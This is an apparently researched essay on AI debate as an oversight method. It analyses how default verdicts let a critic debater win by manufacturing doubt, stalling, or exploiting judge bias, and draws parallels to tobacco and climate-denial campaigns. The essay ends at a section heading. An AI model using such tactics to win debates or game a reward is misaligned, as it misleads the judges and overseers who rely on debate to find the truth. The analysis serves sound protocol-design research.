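# Manufactured doubt in AI debates that end without a clear winner

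## How an AI debate is decided, and what happens when the judge cannot tell

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater earns reward for winning, so what one gains the other loses. This competition is meant to make the debaters expose each other's mistakes, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still see who is right.

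Sometimes the judge cannot tell which side is right, because time runs out or the dispute comes down to something that nobody in the debate can check. The procedure still has to produce a result, which is then the default verdict. If the default favours one side, that side can win without proving anything as long as the question stays open, and debaters have ways of keeping it open. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone raises because they benefit from leaving a question unsettled, regardless of what is true.

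### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They started with tasks that people can demonstrate to an AI system directly. Some harder tasks are ones people cannot perform but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and someone then has to point that out. Continuing this exchange of criticisms leads to debate.

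In their game, both debaters see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge could referee strong debaters. Suppose one debater states how many primes lie below a number so large that nobody can check the answer by counting. The debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent names that half, the first debater splits it again, and after enough halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using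 complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who reads one system's answer can check problems in the class NP, while the same judge watching two ideal debaters can check problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger.

Whether any of this carries over to human judges and messy questions depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. In their small experiment, two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. Between them they revealed six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. That is encouraging, but the digit game, like the prime game, conveniently always ends in something the judge can read off, in this case by comparing two scores.

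### Training, verdicts and the two seating plans

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AI systems. The debaters are trained with the verdicts as reward, and afterwards the system can state its answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is a current example. They trained one Gemini model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

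Other researchers use debate only to reach a verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) trained no models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had a stronger model answer 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, then tested whether a debate helped a weaker model label the answers right or wrong. It helped in three of the five model pairings they tried.

When debate is used only to label answers, a poor default produces at most one wrong label per unsettled case. In training, the same default repeatedly rewards whatever behaviour left the case unsettled, and the debaters learn from those rewards.

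Debates also differ in whether the debaters defend rival answers or argue over a single one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend rival statements about a little-known technology, one true and one false, and a judge chose between them. In the single-answer form, a proposer offers an answer and a critic disputes it. Kenton and colleagues used this form. Elasky and colleagues did too, but let the critic agree with the proposer if it assessed the answer as correct.

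Software review suits the proposer and critic form well. Suppose a proposer has changed how an online shop retries failed card payments, and argues that the change is safe to ship. The critic objects that two servers could pick up the same failed payment at once and charge the customer twice. The proposer replies that a lock prevents this, and the critic answers that the lock may expire early under heavy load. Neither debater can reproduce a busy day's traffic to test this before the debate ends, so the judge does not know whether the lock holds. Under the team's rule, the change does not ship because the dispute is unresolved.

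When two debaters defend rival answers and the debate is not settled, both answers remain possible, and it may not be obvious which should win. If instead one debater proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, it is tempting to treat an answer that was not shown to be right as wrong, often without anyone deciding to.

### Where default verdicts come from

The team in the payment example wrote down its default. Debate research also has written defaults, sometimes where a reader would not look for them. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct and to reply with one debater's name, with no option for "cannot tell". Their instructions also set a default for one kind of doubtful case. A solution could use standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge had to count it as incorrect if it cited an advanced result without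 proving it in full. This rule is sensible because a proposer may invent theorems, but it also means that a right answer loses if it relies on a real theorem that the proposer did not prove in full.

Sometimes the question put to the judge implicitly sets which side wins by default. In the version of debate that *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses, the judge decides whether the transcript proves that the proposer's answer is right. An answer that is true but unproved therefore gets a "no", which favours the opponent. In theory, a proposer with the correct answer always has a winning line of argument, but the paper points out that the proposer may not be able to find it.

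*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter written rule. The proposer breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which of those are true. The critic picks one to examine, the proposer breaks that one down too, and so on until a person can check what is left. For example, a claim might count as true if most published papers on the subject support it. If the proposer says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, then the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the papers said to support the claim has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of finding a misreported one. If the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

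Li and colleagues therefore let the critic object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer loses immediately if the objection holds. Their measure of sensitivity is 4 for the two-thirds majority and *n* for a claim that is true only if all *n* of its parts are true. "This change is safe" is usually a claim of the second kind, because one faulty component is enough to make the change unsafe. If there are many components and the limit on sensitivity is low, the proposer of a perfectly safe change would lose unless it found a less sensitive argument.

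*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an earlier protocol that also needs arguments to be stable under small errors. When they are not, it returns no answer. The closely related later protocol rules against the proposer on the same kind of question.

In the older protocols, according to Buhl and colleagues, a debater who cannot find a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so an unrefuted argument stands by default. This can favor either the proposer or the critic. In the payment dispute, the unrefuted argument might be the critic's story about the expiring lock, or forty pages from the proposer arguing that the lock never expires. A wrong argument can also survive. This is most awkward when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

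If no rule covers the case, the judge tends to fall back on prior opinion. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Carro and colleagues measured it by asking judges before and after the debate which statement they believed. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, so debate did move people towards the truth, but more than two in five still ended up believing the false statement. The totals don't show how many of these judges kept their old opinion and how many were won over by the wrong debater. Results for AI judges were more mixed. In the runs where nobody steered their starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

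AI judges also differ in their bias before a debate begins. Elasky and colleagues found that when shown only a proposed answer, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted too few correct answers, while Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many wrong ones. Under the same rules, a critic would therefore have an advantage with Claude and a disadvantage with the other two. This bias is also why Elasky and colleagues did not use plain accuracy as their main score. If three quarters of the answers are right, a judge can score 75% without checking anything by calling every answer correct.

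*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which this sort of default can be calculated exactly. The model treats the world as a long list of features. The debaters take turns revealing features truthfully, and the judge updates correctly on each one but can consider only a limited number. Suppose the payment change is safe only if ten components are all sound, all ten are sound, and the judge starts out giving each of them even odds. If the proposer has time to demonstrate only eight, the judge puts the chance that the whole change is safe at 1/2 × 1/2, or one in four, and sides with the critic, who has shown nothing wrong with the change. Kovařík and Carey say that on such questions the side with the false answer only has to avoid helping.

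With nine components demonstrated, the judge's estimate in this model is exactly one half. Both debaters then score the same, and Kovařík and Carey break the tie at random. This favors neither the proposer nor the critic, but it gives a debater who would otherwise have lost an even chance of winning. Their model also shows how such a debater might reach a tie by stalling. One side reveals a feature that looks like a fatal problem, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal another feature that fixes it. In a more damaging version, answering a single objection takes the opponent several turns. If this goes on long enough, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

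The last and least visible source of defaults is the program that reads an AI judge's verdict from the text the judge writes. Sometimes the program cannot read the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited AI models that judge which of two responses, A or B, is better. In one experiment, pairs of judge models debated their verdicts for up to three rounds on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. If the program could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded A. If it could not read one in a later round, it kept the previous verdict.

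Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last when the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1. Pairs of similar models gained between 0.5 and 5 points. Debate may explain some of the larger gain, but the program recorded verdicts it couldn't read as A, which is right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly spread. If the small model's first verdict was garbled, any readable verdict afterwards could look like a change of mind. The program saved neither the models' raw responses nor a record of which verdicts it had failed to read. Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how much of the gain came from deliberation without running the experiment again, and they ask that future reports include such logs. If a software team's review tool worked the same way, with "safe to ship" as option A, it would approve a change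 whenever it couldn't read the verdict.

These defaults can operate together. In the DeepMind experiment, a written rule settled how to treat unproved citations, but the judge could not decline to answer, so its own leanings had to decide every other doubtful case. For questions that are too hard, Irving and colleagues had instead wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They also recognized that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

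### Ship, or do not ship

In the payment example, if the debate ends with the question of the lock still open and the default is "do not ship", the critic wins whether or not a double charge could ever happen. The critic needs only an unanswerable objection, one that the proposer cannot refute to the judge's satisfaction within the debate, even if the objection is wrong. Manufactured doubt is hard to punish because an honest critic with a real worry about the lock would produce much the same transcript.

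If the default is "ship", the roles reverse. The critic now has to establish that customers will be charged twice, and the proposer gains from confusion. If the bug is real, the proposer can respond with an account of lock timing that the judge cannot follow and the critic has no turns left to untangle, and the change ships with the bug. The choice of default therefore affects which mistakes accumulate. "Do not ship" produces false rejections (rulings against a correct answer), and "ship" produces false acceptances (rulings for a wrong one).

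Elasky and colleagues make a decent case for leaning towards rejection when the verdict is used as a training reward. Accepting a wrong answer, they argue, teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right answer merely withholds a reward. That seems correct about the proposer, but it leaves out the critic. At least in a game like the one Kenton and colleagues ran, where the critic receives whatever share of the reward the proposer does not, a false rejection also rewards the critic for the objection that caused it.

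In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays unsettled, and the standard of proof is how sure the judge must be before ruling for the side that carries the burden. In the payment debate, the proposer carries the burden, and the size of that disadvantage depends on the standard. If the judge ends up 80% sure that the change is safe, it ships under a 60% standard but not under a 95% standard. Under the 95% standard, a critic can block the change just by keeping the judge's doubt above 5%.

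## How the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used doubt

In the payment example the default is that nothing ships, so doubt helps the critic. Cigarettes, petrol and coal were already on sale when evidence of their harm appeared, and they stayed on sale until that evidence persuaded governments and customers. The default therefore favoured the companies, and the people who wanted restrictions carried the burden of proof. Both industries worked to keep the question of harm open. Lawsuits and leaks have exposed internal documents that let historians trace how they did it in unusual detail.

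### Tobacco

In December 1953, as newspapers reported experiments on mice that linked smoking to cancer, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less dangerous than a rival's, according to the Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America* (2007). The government filed the brief to defend a later judgment against the industry, so it argues for one side, but it cites the trial judge's numbered findings throughout.

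On January 4, 1954, the companies replied publicly with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which filled a page in more than 400 newspapers. Its sponsors wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They named no other cause. They said they believed their products were harmless, and they promised to pay for research with the advice of scientists who had no stake in the industry.

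Some of the Frank Statement fairly described the science at the time, and a careful sceptic with no financial interest in tobacco could have agreed with much of it. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled heavily against the companies, but she also found that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964.

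R.J. Reynolds's internal research contradicted what the tobacco industry told the public. In 1956 the company's chemists reported that they had isolated benzpyrene, which they called highly carcinogenic, from cigarette smoke. The next year the industry's research committee announced that scientists had not isolated it. In 1962 an internal Reynolds report described the evidence against smoking as overwhelming and the evidence on the other side as scant. In 1984 the company was still telling the public that the matter was an open controversy.

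The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave people a reason to wait. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, had persuaded the tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, his firm also ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building. The committee paid for many studies, and in 1968 the industry boasted of more than 300. Kessler found that the science always came second to public relations and that industry lawyers directed some projects to get favourable results.

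The committee also wrote directly to people whom the public trusted. It sent one booklet to 176,800 American doctors, and another 15,000 copies went to editors, reporters and members of Congress. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the booklet in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in a passage quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*.

The most famous document from the tobacco industry's campaign is a Brown & Williamson proposal, usually dated 1969, for cigarette advertisements that would carry text about smoking and health. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, "since it is the best means of competing" with the facts already in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the passage and reports that the company went on to develop such advertisements and test them on focus groups. The author added, in a line quoted less often, that a controversy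 would create an opening to tell people the "real facts" about smoking. One of the campaign's aims, according to a companion paper, was to remove a "false conviction" that cigarettes cause cancer. The marketing staff may have been entirely cynical, or they may have believed their own case, and the plan would have worked equally well either way.

Three years later Fred Panzer, who handled public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote a memorandum about what he called the industry's holding strategy of nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him as writing that it consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

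Sometimes the industry went further and attacked a sound study for an error it did not contain. A 1981 study of more than 90,000 non-smoking Japanese women found a higher risk of lung cancer among the wives of heavy smokers. The Tobacco Institute announced that a mathematical mistake invalidated the result. The Department of Justice recounts that the Institute's own consultant advised it that the study was right and the accusation wrong. The Institute ran the accusation anyway, in a campaign that reached over 56 million people, most of whom could not check it because they lacked training in statistics. In an AI debate, such an accusation would be a spurious critique, meaning an attack that identifies no real error.

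The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written against organised crime. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler made 4,088 findings of fact and concluded that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers. But she held that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) upheld most of her ruling on appeal.

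By then the industry needed a different argument, because smokers were suing over their illnesses. In court, it helped the companies to say that the danger had been common knowledge. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, summed up the new line as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The two claims fit together awkwardly, but the first let the companies blame smokers for their own illnesses, and the second let them deny having hidden anything.

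### Climate change

In December 1997, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft plan for opposing the treaty. People from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several policy groups had helped write the plan.

Walker (1998), in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, began by complaining that opponents of the treaty had argued about its cost and left the science to the other side. In Walker's view, this made the United States look selfish and missed an opportunity. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists thought there was too little evidence of long-term climate change caused by people.

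The plan defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and supporters of the treaty seemed out of touch with reality. It proposed a media programme, costing $600,000 before paid advertising, that would recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate. Another $5 million would set up a data centre, whose work would include briefing Congress and journalists and commissioning a full critique of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The suggested measures of progress were opinion polls, the share of news articles that raised questions, and the number of radio appearances by doubting scientists, none of which was a scientific result.

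The plan was a draft seeking funding, so it is better evidence of what its writers wanted than of what they achieved. AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats* notes that the plan leaked to *The New York Times* the same year. The plan also cannot explain why the United States never ratified the treaty, because in July 1997, nine months before Walker's memo, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

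Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate" in a memo that The New Republic's *Frank Luntz On How To Pass A Climate Bill* dates to 2002. He reasoned that voters thought scientists disagreed about global warming and would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. When a PBS interviewer brought up the memo, Luntz said he had never crafted anything for the Bush administration. He later worked with the Environmental Defense Fund on polling in support of climate legislation.

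These documents show what advisers recommended. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) measured what ExxonMobil said to different audiences. They classified 187 documents by their position on whether climate change was real and caused by people. About 80% of the peer-reviewed papers and internal documents acknowledged that it was. Only 12% of the company's editorial-style advertisements in *The New York Times* did, and 81% expressed doubt, according to the study's abstract.

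ExxonMobil raised a fair objection to the study's method. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and many of the advertisements were Mobil's while much of the research was Exxon's, so a gap between the advertisements and the research might reflect two companies with different views. Vijay Swarup of ExxonMobil published a comment criticising the study, and Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* added further documents and examined the companies separately. Supran and Oreskes found that Mobil had done mainstream climate research of its own while its advertisements cast doubt on that science, and that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public.

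Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes later tested the company's private science in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They compared the warming that its scientists had projected between 1977 and 2003 with what then happened. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projection was 0.2°C of warming per decade, which matched the projections of independent scientists.

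### How the method worked

Neither industry had to offer a theory of its own. The tobacco companies never needed a rival explanation of lung cancer, and Walker's group proposed a critique of the existing climate research without offering a competing forecast. This made their position easier to defend, because a single good experiment can refute a bad theory, but almost any experimental result is compatible with the claim that "we do not know enough yet."

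The companies could also keep demanding more proof. In 1954 they objected that statistics could not show cause. In 1967 a Philip Morris executive wanted someone to name the ingredient in smoke that caused disease. By 2000, when the population evidence was no longer seriously disputed, Brown & Williamson said on its website that there was no way to verify that smoking had caused any particular person's illness. That demand is nearly impossible to meet for any disease that non-smokers also get. Scientists could meet each demand and be no closer to settling the dispute, because nobody had fixed a standard of proof in advance.

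Meanwhile the products stayed on the market. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, but the Food and Drug Administration gained clear authority to regulate cigarettes only in 2009. Doubt was one reason for the delay, but the tobacco states were also powerful in Congress and millions of voters smoked. Still, an industry that earns money every year benefits from doubt that postpones the end of the argument, even if it eventually loses. By contrast, the maker of a new medicine has to produce the evidence before selling it.

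Other industries copied the approach, sometimes with the same people. Oreskes and Conway trace the career of Frederick Seitz, a physicist who helped R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and helped found the Marshall Institute, one of the groups behind the 1998 climate plan. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels, who later ran the US workplace safety agency, describes consulting firms that sell this scientific defence to makers of hazardous chemicals. *The science of spin* adds asbestos, opioids and brain injuries in American football, and defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts. That definition fits the tobacco record but is too narrow for AI debate, where a debater might raise an accurate objection that matters only because it leaves the question open.

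### Why good evidence did not settle it

Under the 1998 plan, "balance" in news coverage counted as a success. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether balance is harmless when readers also know how many experts are on each side. Participants read about some issues on which a panel of experts overwhelmingly agreed and others on which the panel was split. Everyone saw the full count of experts for and against. In half the conditions, participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, which should have been redundant given the count.

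Although they had the correct numbers in front of them the whole time, people who read the comments thought the experts agreed less overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues on which most experts agreed and contested ones. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where agreement was strong.

This is worrying for AI debate, where the judge always hears one voice on each side. If a critic must object to every answer, even the soundest answer looks contested. But Koehler measured impressions of how much experts agree, and his experts did not respond to each other. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the two sides did respond to each other, and human judges moved towards the truth on average.

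Doubt can also spread without anyone saying anything false. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, scientists compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often, but they don't know which. Each round, they test whichever treatment currently looks better, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who forwards unaltered results but only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

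A small calculation shows why this is effective. Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, and everyone is deciding between 60% and 40%. If a study of *n* patients has *k* successes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment by

(0.6/0.4)^(2*k* − *n*) = 1.5^(2*k* − *n*).

An average study of ten patients has six successes and multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by 1.5², or 2.25. But about 17% of such studies will have fewer than five successes by chance. With twenty scientists at work, the propagandist typically has three or four discouraging studies to forward each round. Together, these add an average of about −9.4 to the exponent on 1.5, while a policymaker who hears directly from one scientist gets an average of only +2 from that scientist's study. The policymaker becomes increasingly confident that a good treatment is bad, even as the scientists settle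 on the right answer.

If each study has 100 patients instead, fewer than 2% mislead in this way. The forwarded studies then contribute about −1.6, against +20 from the one honest scientist, whose evidence easily outweighs the propagandist's. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that small studies and weak effects help the propagandist. A larger number of scientists can also help the propagandist, because they produce more unlucky results to choose from, but direct contact with more scientists protects the policymakers.

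The model assumes that policymakers take what the propagandist forwards at face value. Real policymakers might ask what had been left out if they knew who was paying, but the tobacco industry often hid that from them. Philip Morris studied second-hand smoke at a laboratory it had acquired in Germany. Only 4 of the 106 studies in a 1994 status report were ever published, and according to the Department of Justice, those were the ones with results that suited the industry.

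### Telling harmful dissent from honest dissent

It would help to have a test that catches the Tobacco Institute and spares the careful sceptic of 1954. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They were concerned with dissent that damages science itself, for example by tying researchers up in answering bad objections or making them afraid to state their conclusions plainly. They argued that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if four conditions hold together:

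- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates established standards of the field;
- the dissenters refuse to tolerate risks to producers, at the public's expense;
- the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

The risk to producers here is that a harmless product gets restricted, and the risk to the public is that a dangerous one does not. The industry's attack on the Japanese study meets all four conditions fairly easily. The test is appealing because it leaves out motive, so people can apply it without knowing what the dissenter intends or waiting forty years for a court to open the files.

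In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann examine the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent, which are bad faith, failure to follow the rules of science, and the risks it imposes on others. They argue that none is adequate. Motives are hard to establish, and a critic with bad motives may still have a good point. Scientists legitimately disagree about what the rules require. A toxicologist who thinks the standard tests miss harm at low doses is departing from established standards, but may be doing the public a service. People also disagree about which risks are worth taking, and condemning dissenters for weighing them differently means taking a side in that disagreement. De Melo-Martín and Intemann warn that if institutions act on criteria like these, they will silence some honest critics and give the public a reason to distrust the scientists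 who remain.

Biddle and Leuschner can answer part of this. They require all four conditions at once, and the toxicologist's dissent probably doesn't meet them all, because it protects the public at the producers' expense. The objection about standards is harder to answer. Someone has to decide whether a piece of research violates them, and in a live dispute the two sides often disagree about that. The criteria look most reliable in cases that scientists have already settled, where they are least needed.

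Kessler's court avoided the problem by asking only whether the companies had intended to deceive, which it could do because it had the internal memos. The companies complained that the remedies punished one side of a public debate. Their complaint is the least sympathetic version of the worry about silencing critics.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather reduce the damage that dissent can do. They argue that doubt blocks policy so easily because people treat disputes about values as disputes about science, and then expect all scientists to agree before anyone acts. If a government is willing to act on good but incomplete evidence, a company gains much less by raising one more unanswered question.

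### What carries over to AI debate

A critic under a "do not ship" rule has almost the same incentive as a cigarette company in 1960, and it can answer each piece of evidence by asking for more. If the proposer shows that the lock survives heavy load, the critic can ask about heavy load during a network failure. Honest doubt is again hard to tell from manufactured doubt, and an AI critic may have no counterpart to the Brown & Williamson memo, because training can reward a habit of raising unanswerable objections without any debater choosing it as a strategy.

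However, AI debates lack much of what made the tobacco and fossil fuel industries effective. The industries had money, with more than $600 million going to the Tobacco Institute alone between 1958 and 1999, and many mouthpieces that seemed independent of each other. A judge in an AI debate hears one critic and knows that it is rewarded for objecting.

The critic also faces an opponent of roughly equal ability whose reward depends on answering. In the model of selective sharing, such an opponent could supply the studies that the propagandist left out. The cigarette companies understood how dangerous a rival with the same knowledge could be, which is presumably why they began by agreeing not to compete on safety. After the Surgeon General's report in 1964, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee again stressed the need for a united front. The zero-sum rewards in AI debate are meant to prevent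 that kind of pact.

A debate's fixed length both limits and helps a critic who relies on doubt. Four turns leave little room to keep raising the demand for proof, which industry did over half a century. But the cigarette companies had to keep the question open for years while scientists collected more evidence. The critic of the payment change only has to keep the judge unsure until the last turn, with no risk that something like the Surgeon General's report will later discredit its case.

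The most useful difference is that an AI debate has a designer. The tobacco and oil companies inherited a default that suited them and defended it in legislatures and courts. Nobody could rerun the 1950s with cigarettes kept off the market until the companies had proved them safe. The designer of a debate can quickly change the default for debates without a clear winner, or run the debate on questions with known answers and count how often the critic blocks a correct answer.

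## Why doubt pays the side that the default favours

Before changing a default, the designer of a debate needs to know why doubt pays. In the payment dispute, where an open question means that the change does not ship, the critic's incentive rests on four premises:

1. The critic wins if the question stays open.
2. The critic can raise objections that the proposer cannot answer before the debate ends.
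3. The judge becomes less sure of the proposer's answer after hearing them.
4. The critic loses nothing by raising an objection that fails.

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a critic who concedes when the proposer's answer is correct gets 0. A critic who objects gets *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the objection succeeds. Objecting is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it works only once in a hundred debates. Objecting is also the best response to a wrong answer, so the critic does not need to find out whether the answer is right.

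A critic can win many more debates by objecting to safe changes as well as unsafe ones. For example, it might review 100 changes, 80 of them safe, and win 90% of the time when it objects to an unsafe change and 25% of the time when it objects to a safe one. It would win 18 debates by objecting only to the unsafe changes and 38 by objecting to everything, and more than half of those 38 wins would be false rejections. That share grows as the proposer improves. If 99 of the 100 changes were safe, the critic could expect about one win from objecting only to the unsafe change and about 26 from objecting to everything.

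This shows what is rewarded, which may differ from what a critic learns. If *p* is tiny, a critic in training may rarely find an objection that works. The premises also depend on how the designer sets up the debate. In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so Irving and colleagues could say that nobody has to argue for a falsehood. A critic whose only job is to dispute the proposer's answer cannot agree with it, even when it is correct. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, but they were not training it, so it gave up no reward by agreeing.

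The default gives the most help to the side it favours when the standard of proof is close to certainty. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008) describes this in environmental regulation. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so if agencies cannot regulate until the evidence is unambiguous, opponents can defeat most regulations or delay them, often for decades.

Companies have to pay to create doubt. In the economic model in *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), an industry buys costly reports to influence a government that maximises welfare as citizens perceive it. A critic in a debate gives up only one turn to object, and it has little other use for that turn. People who raise false alarms also tend to lose credibility, but the judge in the DeepMind experiment did not change during training, so it could not learn to distrust a critic that objected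 to everything.

Debate rules can penalise failed objections. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, unlike in competitive debating, where speakers lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. A critic who lists ten objections could then lose if the proposer exposed a flaw in any one of them. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who found one of the ten convincing might still believe it after the proposer had exposed another as misleading. The rule also doesn't penalise a flawed objection that the proposer cannot expose.

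### Lies, omissions and honest doubt

A critic can do all this without lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most common definition of lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition, a critic who says "The lock may expire early under heavy load" is not lying if they cannot rule it out.

Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim, this does not help much against doubt. The proposer can refute the critic's claim that the code never renews the lock by pointing to the line that renews it, but if the critic says that the renewal might come too late, the proposer has to rule out every way that could happen.

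Manufactured doubt also differs from omission, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count as lying either, because an omission involves no statement. Suppose the critic notices that the bank rejects duplicate charges but doesn't mention it. The proposer can fix this by mentioning the bank's check, just as an opponent could supply the studies that the propagandist left out in the model by Weatherall and colleagues. But to answer the worry about the lock, the proposer would need a fact that neither debater has.

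Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, explains doubt-mongering using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker shares their purpose and gives them about as much information as that purpose requires. When a speaker dwells on the reasons for doubt and barely mentions the reasons for belief, listeners assume the evidence is balanced the same way. The speaker has then implied more doubt than the evidence supports, without saying anything untrue.

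A judge in an AI debate should not assume that the critic is being cooperative, because the judge knows that the critic is rewarded for objecting. But Rosenstock points out that companies switch between sounding cooperative and acting as self-interested businesses, as convenient. A critic could similarly concede a few small points to sound helpful before raising the objection it needs.

Honest doubt is the hardest thing to tell apart from manufactured doubt, because the transcripts can look the same. A critic is manufacturing doubt if they would have raised the worry whatever the truth was. Rosenstock describes a similar problem in telling sincere ethical commitments from insincere ones, writing that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected".

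Rosenstock suggests looking instead for signals that are hard to fake. A slow gazelle could not leap high in front of a predator, so the leap shows that a gazelle is agile. Bright colours are a less reliable sign that a frog is poisonous, because harmless frogs copy them. In the payment dispute, a test run in which one customer is charged twice would be like the leap, since the critic could hardly produce it if the bug did not exist. "The lock may expire" is more like the colouring, because the critic could say it whether or not the bug existed.

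### What an objection should do to the judge's belief

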